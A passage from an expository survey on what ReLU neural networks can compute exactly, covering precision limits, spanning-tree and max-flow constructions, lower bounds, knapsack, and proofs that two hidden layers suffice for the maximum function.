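which is 1 from a upwards and 0 at every grid point below a. Each additional bit of precision doubles the weight, which reaches about 16.8 million at q = 23. An error in x just below the threshold grows by the same factor.

Whether a network of a given depth can compute a function exactly can depend on what kind of numbers its weights are. According to *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026), a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of 10, 11 or 12 numbers exactly if its weights can be any fractions, but not if they must all be finite decimals, which rules out fractions such as 1/3. Every binary floating-point number is a finite decimal (1/8 is 0.125, for instance), so a network with two hidden layers and weights stored in that format can't compute these maximums exactly, even if the computer does the arithmetic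 without rounding. A tournament of pairwise comparisons avoids the problem by using four hidden layers for these sizes, with weights that are all 0, 1 or −1.

The Boolean formulas also assume that their inputs are exactly 0 or 1. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.9, AND returns 0.8 and XOR returns 0.2. This can matter for security, because an attacker may be able to feed a network values that a digital circuit would not accept. A 2025 talk, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*, links past attacks to the mismatch between bits and real numbers, and reports that attackers can break the natural ReLU versions of block ciphers in linear time. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to build cryptographic functions into neural networks, and its code includes a neural version of AES with an optional protection mechanism.

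Small errors can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose a tree of XOR gates receives 1,024 bits that should all be 0 but are all 0.001. Each gate adds its two inputs, so the error doubles at every level and reaches 0.512 after nine levels. The last gate returns 1.024 − 2 × 0.024 = 0.976, but the correct parity is 0. The zigzag and triangle constructions return the same wrong value, because they depend on the same sum.

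Rounding each input first, with a gap around 1/2 as before, prevents this. The function

2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4)

returns 0 for every x up to 1/4 and 1 for every x from 3/4 upwards. With two additional neurons per bit, the parity network becomes exact again for errors of up to 1/4. Inputs between 1/4 and 3/4 still produce intermediate values.

Shortest-path networks are much less sensitive. If every edge length in the four-node example is off by at most 0.001, the length of every path of up to three edges is off by at most 0.003, and so is the minimum of those lengths.

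Error also accumulates in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, where a system applies if-then rules repeatedly to a set of facts. Instead of ReLU, its gates use sigmoids, S-shaped functions that approach 0 and 1 but never reach either. Every pass therefore slightly raises the value of statements that do not follow from the rules, and after enough passes the system would accept all of them as true. The paper's theorem guarantees correct answers for at least 99 passes if up to 100 rules share a conclusion, and for about 360,000 if no more than 10 do. A ReLU gate can avoid this error because its output is exactly zero for negative inputs.

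The paper also tests the network with random noise added to the constructed weights. The weights that select each rule's conditions are +10 or −10 before the sigmoid. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 caused no errors on any of four rule sets. At a standard deviation of 2.5, accuracy was still 100 per cent on the smallest set, which has 32 rules, but only 18.3 per cent on the largest, which has 648. The failures come mainly from weights whose sign the noise reverses, so a construction with more weights tolerates less noise on each one. The largest set has 326,592 weights that select conditions, and about ten of them would change sign at that noise level.

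### Existence without convergence

None of these constructions involves training. *Differentiable Horn Programs* states that its theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent converges to them or even to a useful region around them.

The paper also describes how making gates more exact can make the network harder to train. Sharper gates separate true statements from false ones more reliably, but they make the loss steeper near decision boundaries, which may slow learning. A gate that was exactly zero below its threshold would remove the limit on the number of passes, but its gradient vanishes at the boundary, which would obstruct training.

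The ReLU step gate has a similar problem. Its slope is zero except in an interval of width 2^(−(q+1)) just below the threshold, and no grid points lie inside that interval. A small change in a therefore doesn't affect the output for grid inputs away from the threshold, so the gradient at those inputs doesn't indicate which way to move a.

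## Spanning trees and maximum flow without branching

Textbook algorithms often branch, which means they compare two numbers and choose the next step based on the comparison. A ReLU network can't copy such a branch for arbitrary real inputs, because the network's output is continuous, while the branch's output may jump as one number passes the other.

Such a jump occurs in the maximum flow problem. Given a directed graph with a capacity on each arc, the task is to send as much flow as possible from a source s to a sink t without exceeding any capacity, and with equal inflow and outflow at every other node. The Edmonds–Karp algorithm repeatedly looks for a path from s to t that has capacity left on every arc, choosing one with the fewest arcs, and sends as much flow along it as will fit. Suppose a route from s through a to t has capacity 1 on both arcs, and a direct arc from s to t has capacity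 c. If c = 0, the first path goes through a, so the arc from s to a carries 1 after the first step. If c = 0.001, the first path is the direct arc, so the arc from s to a carries 0 after that step.

No ReLU network can reproduce that intermediate flow for all capacities. The final flow doesn't have this problem, because the arc from s to a carries 1 whatever c is. A network might therefore compute the final answer by other steps. Hertrich and Sering (2021), in *ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation*, found such steps for maximum flow and minimum spanning trees.

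### Max-affine arithmetic programs

Hertrich and Sering write their algorithms as max-affine arithmetic programs, a restricted kind of pseudocode. A program may set a variable to an affine combination of other variables, or to the maximum or minimum of several such combinations. It may run blocks in sequence or in parallel, and it may repeat a block a number of times that depends only on the size of the problem. It has no if-statements, so it executes the same instructions on every input of a given size.

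Each program has three costs, which correspond to the hidden layers, width and size of a network:

| Instruction | Layers | Width | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum or minimum of k terms | log₂ k, rounded up | 2k | 4k |
| Blocks in sequence | sum | largest | sum |
| Blocks in parallel | largest | sum | sum |

Hertrich and Sering prove that for every such program, there is a ReLU network of this complexity that computes the same function. Conversely, every ReLU network can be written as a program whose complexity is larger by at most a constant factor, because the program can compute each neuron as a maximum of 0 and an affine combination. To show that a small network exists, one can therefore write a program and calculate its complexity. The networks may have connections that skip layers, so carrying a value forward requires no neurons.

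### The value of a minimum spanning tree

A spanning tree of a graph with n nodes is a set of n − 1 edges that connects all the nodes, and a minimum spanning tree is one with the smallest total weight. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges from lightest to heaviest and keeps each one that doesn't close a cycle, so it branches on the order of the weights.

The program of Hertrich and Sering removes one node at a time instead. Let x_ij be the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. To remove node n:

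1. Let y be the smallest weight of any edge at node n.
2. Replace every other weight x_ij with min(x_ij, x_in + x_jn − y).
3. Find the value for the remaining n − 1 nodes with the new weights, and add y.

With two nodes left, the value is the weight of the only edge.

Take a triangle with x₁₂ = 5, x₁₃ = 2 and x₂₃ = 4. Removing node 3 gives y = min(2, 4) = 2, and the new weight between nodes 1 and 2 is min(5, 2 + 4 − 2) = 4. The value is 2 + 4 = 6, which is correct, since the best tree leaves out the edge of weight 5. If x₁₂ is 3 instead, the new weight is min(3, 4) = 3 and the value is 5. Written out as a network, the triangle needs only two neurons:

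x₁₃ + x₂₃ − ReLU(x₁₃ + ReLU(x₂₃ − x₁₃) − x₁₂).

The recursion works because some minimum spanning tree always contains the lightest edge at node n. If a tree lacks this edge, adding it closes a cycle, and removing the other edge at n on that cycle gives a tree that is no heavier. Once the program has added this edge's weight y to the total, connecting i and j through n adds a further x_in + x_jn − y. Suppose the lightest edge leads to node 1. Connecting node i to node 1 through n then adds exactly x_in, the weight of the edge from i to n. A detour between two other nodes adds at least as much weight as a detour from one of them to node 1, so it is never needed in an optimal tree.

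For n nodes, the program makes about n³/6 pairwise comparisons. With 100 nodes it makes 166,551, while the complete graph has 100⁹⁸ spanning trees. The network has size O(n³), meaning at most a constant times n³, and O(n log n) hidden layers. Missing edges get a very large weight, as in the shortest-path network.

The network returns the weight of the tree but not the tree itself. In the triangle, as x₁₂ rises past 4, the edge between 2 and 3 replaces the edge between 1 and 2 in the best tree. The total weight changes continuously, but a list with a 1 for each edge in the tree and a 0 for each other edge would jump.

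### What subtraction buys

The recursion comes from Fomin, Grigoriev and Koshevoy (2013), in *Subtraction-free complexity, cluster transformations, and spanning trees*, who studied circuits that add, multiply and divide. Their target was the spanning tree polynomial, which multiplies the edge variables of each tree and adds up the products. For a triangle with variables a, b and c, it is ab + ac + bc, and removing the node where a and b meet gives

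ab + ac + bc = (a + b)(c + ab/(a + b)).

Replacing addition with minimum, multiplication with addition, and division with subtraction turns the right-hand side into min(a, b) + min(c, a + b − min(a, b)), which is the program above for three nodes. This replacement, called tropicalisation, is valid because minimum and addition obey the same algebraic rules as addition and multiplication. The original circuit mustn't subtract, because minimum has no inverse. One can't always recover a from b and min(a, b).

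Division in the polynomial circuit becomes subtraction in the network. Jerrum and Snir, in *Some Exact Complexity Results for Straight-Line Computations over Semirings* (1982), proved that for spanning trees directed away from a root, a circuit with only addition and multiplication, and so no division, needs at least 2^(cn) gates for some constant c > 0 and all large n. Jukna (2015), in *Lower Bounds for Tropical Circuits and Dynamic Programs*, explains why min-plus circuits, the tropical circuits that use minimum, do no better on such problems. A lower bound for the polynomial carries over when all the sums being compared have the same length, and here each has n − 1 edges. Jukna and Seiwert later proved an exponential lower bound for undirected trees.

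In the triangle, a + b − min(a, b) equals max(a, b). A min-plus circuit can't compute this maximum, even as an intermediate result, because minimum and addition preserve concavity and the maximum of two numbers isn't concave. A ReLU network can compute it because its weights may be negative, which allows subtraction.

ReLU networks can also multiply a value by any constant, which min-plus circuits cannot do, but this does not seem to explain the saving. Hertrich, Kober and Loho (2025) report in *Arithmetic Circuits and Neural Networks for Regular Matroids* that similar lower bounds hold for the circuits in *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (2026), which allow multiplication by constants but not subtraction.

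### A maximum flow in a fixed number of steps

For maximum flow, Hertrich and Sering's network can return the flow on every arc because an optimal flow can vary continuously with the capacities. Like Edmonds–Karp, their algorithm uses short paths first, but it doesn't check which arcs have capacity left or how long the shortest path is. It goes through the path lengths k = 1, 2, …, n − 1 in order and calls a subroutine m times for each, where m is the number of arcs. Sending flow along an arc also creates capacity in the opposite direction, so later steps can undo that flow.

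The subroutine has three stages:

1. For every node v and every i up to k, compute the most flow that a single path of exactly i arcs can take from v to t. For i = 1 this is the remaining capacity of the arc from v to t. For larger i, take the minimum of the capacity from v to w and the value for w with i − 1 arcs, and then the maximum over all next nodes w.
2. Start with the value for s and k arcs, and push that much flow from node to node towards t. Never send a node more than its own value from stage 1.
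3. Flow can get stuck where several paths meet. Push any such excess back towards s.

If the shortest path with capacity left has exactly k arcs, the subroutine fills at least one arc on such a path. If the shortest path is longer, the value at s is zero and the call changes nothing. Repeating the subroutine m times therefore uses up all paths of length k, without a test for when to stop.

Consider nodes S, A, B and T with capacities 1 from S to A, 4 from S to B, 2 from B to A, 5 from A to T and 1 from B to T. Only three calls send any flow:

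| k | Path | Flow sent | Arc filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S, A, T | 1 | S to A |
| 2 | S, B, T | 1 | B to T |
| 3 | S, B, A, T | 2 | B to A |

The total is 4. No flow can be larger, because the three full arcs are the only ones that lead from S and B to the other two nodes.

With their reverse directions, the five arcs become ten, so the program makes 3 · 10 = 30 calls. The 27 calls besides these three send nothing. Computing every maximum and minimum in the program takes 4,800 neurons in total, which is three times m²n² = 10² · 4² = 1,600.

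For a graph with n nodes and m arcs, each call uses O(mn) neurons and there are (n − 1)m calls, so Hertrich and Sering's network has size O(m²n²). This is only a factor of n more than the usual running-time bound for Edmonds–Karp, but for 100 nodes and 1,000 arcs m²n² is already 10¹⁰. Nearly all the steps happen in sequence, so the number of layers is also O(m²n²). A much shallower network of polynomial size is unlikely, because maximum flow is P-complete. If an algorithm could also produce its weights efficiently, such a network would give a fast parallel method for every problem solvable in polynomial time.

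### Matching and monotone networks

A matching is a set of edges in which no two edges share a node. In 1965, Edmonds gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the heaviest matching. If the weights have a fixed number of bits, this algorithm can be converted into Boolean circuits and then into a ReLU network of polynomial size. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-size network exists for real weights.

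*Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) settles the question for monotone networks, in which no weight is negative. Each neuron in these networks takes the maximum of two linear combinations, which three ordinary ReLU neurons can also do. The proof turns such a network into a linear program, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. It replaces each neuron y = max(p, q) with the inequalities y ≥ p and y ≥ q. Because no weight is negative, setting y too high cannot lower the output, so minimising the output gives the network's true value. A network with s neurons becomes a linear program with 2s inequalities.

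Rothvoß proved that every linear program for matching needs 2^Ω(n) inequalities, even with extra variables. Every monotone network that computes the weight of the heaviest matching therefore has size 2^Ω(n). A monotone network that never underestimates this value, and overestimates it by a factor of at most 1 + ε for non-negative edge weights, still needs size 2^Ω(min(n, 1/ε)). Both bounds also hold for input-convex networks, which allow negative weights only on connections from the inputs.

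The argument fails for general networks because after a negative weight, a value of y that is too high makes later values too low. Hertrich and Loho show that any network is the difference of two monotone networks of the same size. A small network therefore gives two small linear programs, and the difference between their optimal values is the answer. The virtual extension complexity is the smallest total number of inequalities in such a pair, and it is at most four times the size of the smallest network. In 2024, they had no useful lower bound on this number.

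### Lower bounds for all networks

Black, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* that two linear programs can be exponentially smaller than any single one for the same problem. Their example is related to matching. Given weights on all edges between n nodes, with n even, the problem is to find the heaviest set of edges that leaves some connected component with an odd number of nodes. A single linear program for this problem needs 2^Ω(n) inequalities, so monotone networks also need exponential size. A general ReLU network of size O(n⁸) computes the value exactly. It applies the maximum-flow network to every pair of nodes, sorts the results for each node, and takes the smallest of n alternating sums. As with spanning trees, the exponential bound for monotone networks doesn't carry over to general networks, so the monotone bound for matching is no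 evidence that general networks need exponential size there too.

Their other result does apply to every ReLU network. Matroids generalise the spanning trees of a graph to families of sets, called bases, for which the greedy algorithm always finds the heaviest basis. Hertrich and colleagues had extended the O(n³) spanning-tree network to a special class, the regular matroids. Black and colleagues prove that for almost every matroid on n elements, however, any ReLU network that computes the weight of the heaviest basis has size 2^Ω(n). They use a counting argument, which shows that there are far more matroids than small pairs of linear programs could describe. The proof doesn't identify a particular difficult matroid. A typical matroid also takes exponentially many bits to write down, so the greedy algorithm is fast only if it is given a separate way to check which sets are allowed.

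| Value to compute exactly | Without subtraction | Any ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | exponential | O(n³) |
| Heaviest edge set with an odd component | 2^Ω(n) | O(n⁸) |
| Heaviest matching | 2^Ω(n) | open |
| Heaviest basis of almost every matroid | 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n) |

Matching remains open even for bipartite graphs, where every edge joins one of two groups of nodes to the other.

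### Knapsack, exact and approximate

In the knapsack problem, each item has a profit and a size, and the task is to choose items with the largest total profit and a total size of at most 1. The problem is NP-hard. Hertrich and Skutella (2020), in *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks*, built networks for whole-number profits from the standard dynamic program. Let f(p, i) be the smallest total size of any selection from the first i items with profit at least p. Then

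f(p, i) = min(f(p, i − 1), f(p − pᵢ, i − 1) + sᵢ),

where pᵢ and sᵢ are the profit and size of item i. The two terms correspond to leaving the item out and taking it.

Because pᵢ is an input, the position of the entry f(p − pᵢ, i − 1) in the table changes from one instance to another. So the network connects every possible entry and switches off all but the right one. It can do this exactly because different whole numbers are at least 1 apart. If p* is an upper bound on the best profit, each item takes three hidden layers of width O(p*²), and n items take O(n p*²) neurons.

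The best profit is the largest p for which f(p, n) is at most 1, and this comparison has to happen outside the network. Suppose the items have profits 3, 2 and 2 and sizes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first and third fill the knapsack exactly, so f(5, 3) = 1 and the best profit is 5. If the third item's size grows to 0.401, f(5, 3) rises only to 1.001, but the best profit drops to 4.

Since p* can be huge, Hertrich and Skutella also give an approximate version that rounds profits to P levels. With P = n²/ε, its width is O(n⁴/ε²), however large the profits are. The selection it finds is worth at least 1 − ε times the best. For ten items and a loss of at most 10 per cent, P is 1,000 and the width is on the order of a million.

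They add that no polynomial-size network can be exact unless P = NP. This limit applies to networks with and without subtraction, but it assumes that an algorithm can produce the weights efficiently. Without that assumption, the limit depends on the stronger hypothesis that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

It is unknown whether the width must grow with the square of p*. In 2020, Hertrich and Skutella trained networks with three hidden layers to carry out one step of the dynamic program, for 25 values of p* from 3 to 75, and widened each until its mean squared error was at most 0.005. The required width fitted a quadratic curve better than a straight line (p-value 0.011). They caution that the extra width may reflect the difficulty of training larger networks rather than a limit on what narrower ones can represent.

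## How many layers exact computation needs

In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that for every ReLU network, another with two hidden layers computes exactly the same function. The maximum-flow network, for example, has on the order of m²n² hidden layers, but two are enough to compute the same flow. The two-layer network may need far more neurons than the original, and its weights may be fractions that a computer can't store exactly.

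The theorem disproves a 2021 conjecture by Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella that the number of layers needed keeps growing with the number of inputs. Nearly all the work on the question since 2021 concerns one function, max_n.

### Why the maximum decides the question

Wang and Sun's theorem writes every piecewise linear function f of n inputs as

f(x) = σ₁ max_(n+1)(A₁(x)) + … + σₛ max_(n+1)(Aₛ(x)),

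where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 and each Aᵢ is an affine map that turns the n inputs into n + 1 numbers. For example, the median of x, y and 0 is

(x + y) − max(0, x, y) + max(0, −x, −y),

where x + y counts as the maximum of three equal terms. For x = −1 and y = 4, this gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

A network for f can compute the s maxima in parallel, so f needs no more layers than max_(n+1), but the network may need many neurons. According to *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025), the best known bound on s is on the order of p^(n+1), where p is the number of different affine functions among the pieces of f.

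In the other direction, the maximum of x₀, …, xₙ equals

x₀ + max(0, x₁ − x₀, …, xₙ − x₀),

and the second term is a piecewise linear function of n differences. Any depth that suffices for all piecewise linear functions of n inputs therefore suffices for max_(n+1) too.

### One layer is too few, and a tree is enough

One hidden layer can compute max_2 but not max_3. When its third input is zero, max_3 becomes max(0, x, y), which changes slope along three half-lines that meet at the origin. One of them is the lower half of the line x = 0, where the largest value switches from 0 to x. On the upper half, y is the largest, so the slope does not change.

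The output of a neuron in a single hidden layer changes slope along a whole straight line, by the same amount everywhere on it. If several neurons share a line, their changes add together. A network with one hidden layer therefore can't produce a change of slope that stops partway along a line. Mukherjee and Basu first proved this lower bound in 2017. It applies to every n ≥ 3, because setting the other inputs to zero reduces max_n to the same function.

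The standard upper bound comes from a tree of pairwise comparisons, in which each hidden layer keeps the larger number from each pair. Five numbers become three, then two, then one, so the tree computes max_5 in three hidden layers and max_n in log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up.

The 2021 conjecture was that no ReLU network can compute the maximum in fewer layers than this tree. The smallest open case was max_5, which might have needed two or three layers.

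### Five numbers in two layers

Bakaev and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an explicit formula. It treats x₅ separately and puts the other inputs into two pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). It has nine terms:

- Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)
- Rᵢⱼ = max(Q, xᵢ + xⱼ), for i = 1 or 2 and j = 3 or 4
- Pᵢ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(xᵢ, x₃) + max(xᵢ, x₄)), for i = 1 or 2
- Pᵢ = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(xᵢ, x₁) + max(xᵢ, x₂)), for i = 3 or 4

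The maximum of the five inputs is then

½ (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Each term takes two hidden layers. For P₁, the first layer computes max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) and max(x₁, x₄). The second layer takes the maximum of the first of these and the sum of the other two.

For the input (5, 1, 3, 2, 0), the four P terms are 10, 6, 8 and 7, and Q is 6. The R terms are 8, 7, 6 and 6. The formula gives ½ (37 − 27) = 5.

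The proof has two cases. If x₅ is the largest input, 2x₅ is at least as large as the sum of any two inputs. All nine terms then equal 2x₅, and the formula gives ½ (5 − 4) · 2x₅ = x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs: P₂ with R₂₃, P₃ with R₁₃, P₄ with R₁₄, and Q with R₂₄. The formula then gives ½ · 2x₁ = x₁. The same argument covers x₂, x₃ and x₄ after swapping indices.

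The conjecture does hold for some restricted kinds of network, and the formula for max_5 shows what each restriction excludes. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it in 2023 for networks with integer weights, which cannot use the formula's factor of ½. Without that factor, all the weights are integers and the network computes 2 max_5 in two layers, but no two-layer network with integer weights computes max_5.

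Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025) studied networks in which a neuron's output may change slope only where two inputs are equal, which is on the planes of the braid arrangement. To compute the maximum of n inputs, such networks need at least on the order of log log n layers, and they need three for max_5. In the formula above, some neurons change slope where 2x₅ = x₁ + x₂. The maximum doesn't change slope there, so these changes have to cancel in the final sum.

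The formula also subtracts the R terms. An input-convex network can't do this because only its connections from the inputs can have negative weights. Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks. Bakaev and colleagues add that for any fixed depth, some function of only four inputs needs a deeper input-convex network.

Applying the formula recursively computes max_n in ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 layers. For large n, this is about 0.63 times the depth of the tree, but it still grows with n.

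### A computer search up to twelve numbers

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the two-layer result from five numbers to twelve. Searching directly for weights would mean solving nonlinear equations, so the search fixes the hidden layers in advance and looks only for the output weights:

1. **Choose candidate blocks.** A block is the larger of two sums, each with k pairwise maxima. With k = 2, one block is the larger of max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁, x₅) and max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₂, x₄). The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima, and the second compares the sums.
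2. **Use symmetry.** The order of the inputs doesn't affect their maximum. The search therefore adds up each block over all n! ways of relabelling the inputs, which gives a symmetric function.
3. **Restrict to sorted inputs.** Two symmetric functions are equal everywhere if they are equal on the sorted cone, the set of inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. There, each pairwise maximum is the input with the larger index. The block above becomes max(x₂ + x₅, x₃ + x₄), or x₂ + x₅ + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − x₂ − x₅).
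4. **Solve for the coefficients.** The ReLU terms must cancel, and the linear terms must add up to xₙ, which is the maximum on the sorted cone. These conditions are linear equations with rational coefficients, and a computer can solve them without rounding.

The systems grow quickly:

| n | k | Candidate symmetric functions | ReLU terms to cancel | Functions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 131 | 15 | 3 |
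| 6 | 2 | 144 | 35 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4,716 | 1,428 | 69 |
| 10 | 4 | 216,428 | 47,157 | 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 12,337,637 | 1,504,932 | 16,536 |

For six numbers, the solution is

max_6 = F₁/720 + F₂/360 − F₃/1440 − F₄/360,

where each F is the sum of one block over all 720 relabellings. As a quick check, let every input be 1. Each block with k = 2 then equals 2, so each F equals 1,440, and the formula gives 2 + 4 − 1 − 4 = 1. A separate program verifies the full identities in exact arithmetic, so nobody has to trust the more complicated search code.

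In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found different identities for the maximum of five to eight numbers. Their formula for max_5 combines seven symmetric functions instead of three. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network for max_6 with 17 neurons in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second, and a proof that a reader can check without a computer.

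The search stopped at n = 12 because the system for n = 13 was too large for the available computers. Finding no solution at some larger n would have ruled out only these particular blocks. The researchers found solutions in every case they could test, so they conjectured that two layers are always enough.

### Two layers for every piecewise linear function

Brunck and colleagues proved that conjecture about three months later. Their proof represents a maximum of linear functions as a polytope, the convex shape whose corners are among the functions' coefficient vectors. For max_3, those vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. For max_n, they are the corners of a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in n − 1 dimensions.

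Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one polytope to every point of the other. Taking their maximum corresponds to the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes. One hidden layer can therefore produce line segments and sums of segments, such as parallelograms. With a second layer, a network can also produce a pyramid over a parallelepiped (a slanted box), which corresponds to a function of the form

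max(c·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + max(a₂·x, b₂·x) + …).

Brunck and colleagues call this shape a paramid. Two layers are enough to compute max_n if the simplex can be built by adding and subtracting paramids.

Cutting a polytope into pieces adds neurons but no layers. If polytopes A and B together form a larger polytope, its function equals the function of A plus that of B, minus that of their overlap. Cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at its midpoint, for instance, gives

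max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x.

The overlap has a lower dimension than the pieces, so it corresponds to maxima of fewer numbers, which a proof by induction has already covered.

The more concrete of the paper's two proofs enlarges the simplex by a factor of n, moves its centre to the origin, and cuts it according to which coordinates are positive. For n = 3, the enlarged triangle has nine times the original area and is cut into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms, each with twice the original triangle's area. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they need only one hidden layer. For larger n, every piece is either a copy of the original simplex or a sum of simplices of lower dimension.

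A signed sum of paramids then covers each piece a fixed number of times, counting subtractions as negative. For n = 3, it covers each parallelogram once and each small triangle −2 times. Leaving out shapes of lower dimension, the total is −6 times the original triangle, and dividing by −6 gives max_3. For general n, the divisor is n!, up to sign. The sum contains n! · 2^(n−2) paramids, or about 4.9 × 10¹¹ for twelve numbers, not counting the lower-dimensional corrections.

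The paper is a new preprint, but there is good reason to trust its result. The second proof uses different methods, from homological algebra. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, translated the concrete proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The authors checked that the definitions and statements in Lean matched the paper's. Tallavarjula and Rastegar have also posted a proof of the same theorem.

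### Which fractions the weights need

The two-layer theorem allows any fractions as weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved in 2025 that the denominators matter. If a prime number p divides none of the denominators, a network for max_n needs at least log_p n hidden layers. Integers have no denominators, so p can be 2. The denominators of finite decimals have only 2 and 5 as prime factors, so p can be 3. The three classes of weights give different answers for twelve numbers:

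| Weights | Lower bound for max_n, rounded up | Layers for max_12 |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | log₂ n | 4 |
| Finite decimals | log₃ n | 3 or 4 |
| All fractions | 2, for n ≥ 3 | 2 |

The bound also implies that once n exceeds p², some weight in a two-layer network must have a denominator divisible by p. This means a denominator divisible by 2 for five or more numbers, by 3 for ten or more, by 5 for 26 or more, and by 7 for 50 or more. Brunck and colleagues estimate that the weights therefore need about √n bits of precision, and show that a number of bits polynomial in n is enough.

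Floating-point weights are finite decimals, so a network that stores its weights in this form needs more layers as n grows. The construction of Bakaev and colleagues uses only fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 and is within one layer of the log₃ n bound.

Dividing outside the network avoids the problem. Scaling up all the weights of a two-layer network for max_n removes the denominators and gives a two-layer network with integer weights that computes D · max_n, where D is some large integer. This is enough for comparing two maxima, but getting the maximum itself requires dividing by D outside the network.

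### The cost in neurons

Zimmermann simplified the general construction into what he calls the Caterpillar Net and gave exact formulas for its width. The first hidden layer has n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 neurons. The second has 2^O(n log n), compared with 2^Θ(n²) for the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues. This is a large improvement, but the numbers are still enormous:

| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons for 6 numbers | Neurons for 12 numbers |
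|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison tree | 3 for max_6, 4 for max_12 | 17 | 35 |
| Hand-checked network for max_6 | 2 | 58 | – |
| Caterpillar Net | 2 | 315,894 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The hand-checked network shows that the general construction can be much larger than necessary. The networks from the computer search are also wasteful, because summing over all relabellings can give the second layer a factorial number of neurons.

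Safran proved in 2026, using extremal graph theory, that an exact two-layer network for max_n needs width at least on the order of n². This is the best known lower bound. The necessary width could be anywhere between this and the upper bound of 2^O(n log n), so a two-layer network of moderate size might still exist.

Intermediate depths may offer a better trade-off between depth and size. A tree built from copies of the max_5 network computes the maximum of 25 numbers in four layers instead of five, and its size grows only linearly with n. Bakaev and colleagues state that their shallower network, with about log₃ n layers, also has linear size, but their proof doesn't show this. The proof replaces each term with nine others and repeats this step about n/3 times, which would give about 9^(n/3) terms unless many coincide.

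All these weights come from proofs or from exact solutions of linear equations, not from training. Zimmermann proves that suitable output weights exist and gives a formula for them, but notes that evaluating the formula is computationally intractable for large n.

### Approximating the maximum

Most of this cost disappears if a small error is acceptable and the inputs stay within a known range. By the universal approximation theorem, even one hidden layer is then enough. With two hidden layers, a simple construction needs few neurons. Suppose all n inputs lie between 0 and 1, and take m evenly spaced levels t = 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m. For each level, the network computes

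z = m · (ReLU(x₁ − t) + … + ReLU(xₙ − t)),

and then min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z). Its output is the average of these values over all m levels.

A level at or above the largest input contributes 0, and a level at least 1/m below the largest input contributes 1. At most one level lies in between. So the output is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by less than 1/m. For twelve numbers and an error below 0.01, the network needs 1,200 neurons in the first layer and 100 in the second, compared with about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ for the exact Caterpillar Net.

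The approximation fails outside the intended range. The network returns 1 when the largest input is 3, and 0 when all the inputs are negative. The comparison tree is correct in both cases and needs only 35 neurons for twelve numbers, so the approximation is useful only when the number of layers is limited.

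## What small or shallow networks cannot compute

A lower bound on network size holds for every setting of the weights, so it applies to trained networks as well as constructed ones.

Most functions from n bits to one bit need large networks, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions and far fewer small networks. A network of fixed shape with P weights of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. For n = 30, a shape that can compute every function needs at least 2³⁰ bits of weights, or about 34 million 32-bit weights. A shape with ten bits fewer than that minimum can compute at most one in 1,024 of the functions.

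This argument doesn't identify a specific hard function, and proofs about specific functions give much weaker bounds. For circuits of two-input gates, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a best published lower bound of about 3.1n gates and a recent preprint that claims 3.5n. A network with connections that skip layers needs only one ReLU neuron per gate, since xy = ReLU(x + y − 1) for bits. So a proof that such a network needs more than 3.5n neurons for a specific function would also beat both circuit bounds. Researchers get stronger results by restricting the number of layers or the weights, or by using real inputs.

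### Constant depth on bit strings: TC⁰

A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. TC⁰ is the class of functions that circuits of such gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length n. ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many neurons compute the same class, provided that each weight has at most polynomially many bits and an output above 1/2 counts as 1.

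Any threshold circuit can be rewritten with integer weights and then converted into a ReLU network gate by gate. Let z be a gate's weighted sum minus its threshold. Since z is always an integer, the gate exactly equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z), which uses two neurons. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) uses this formula.

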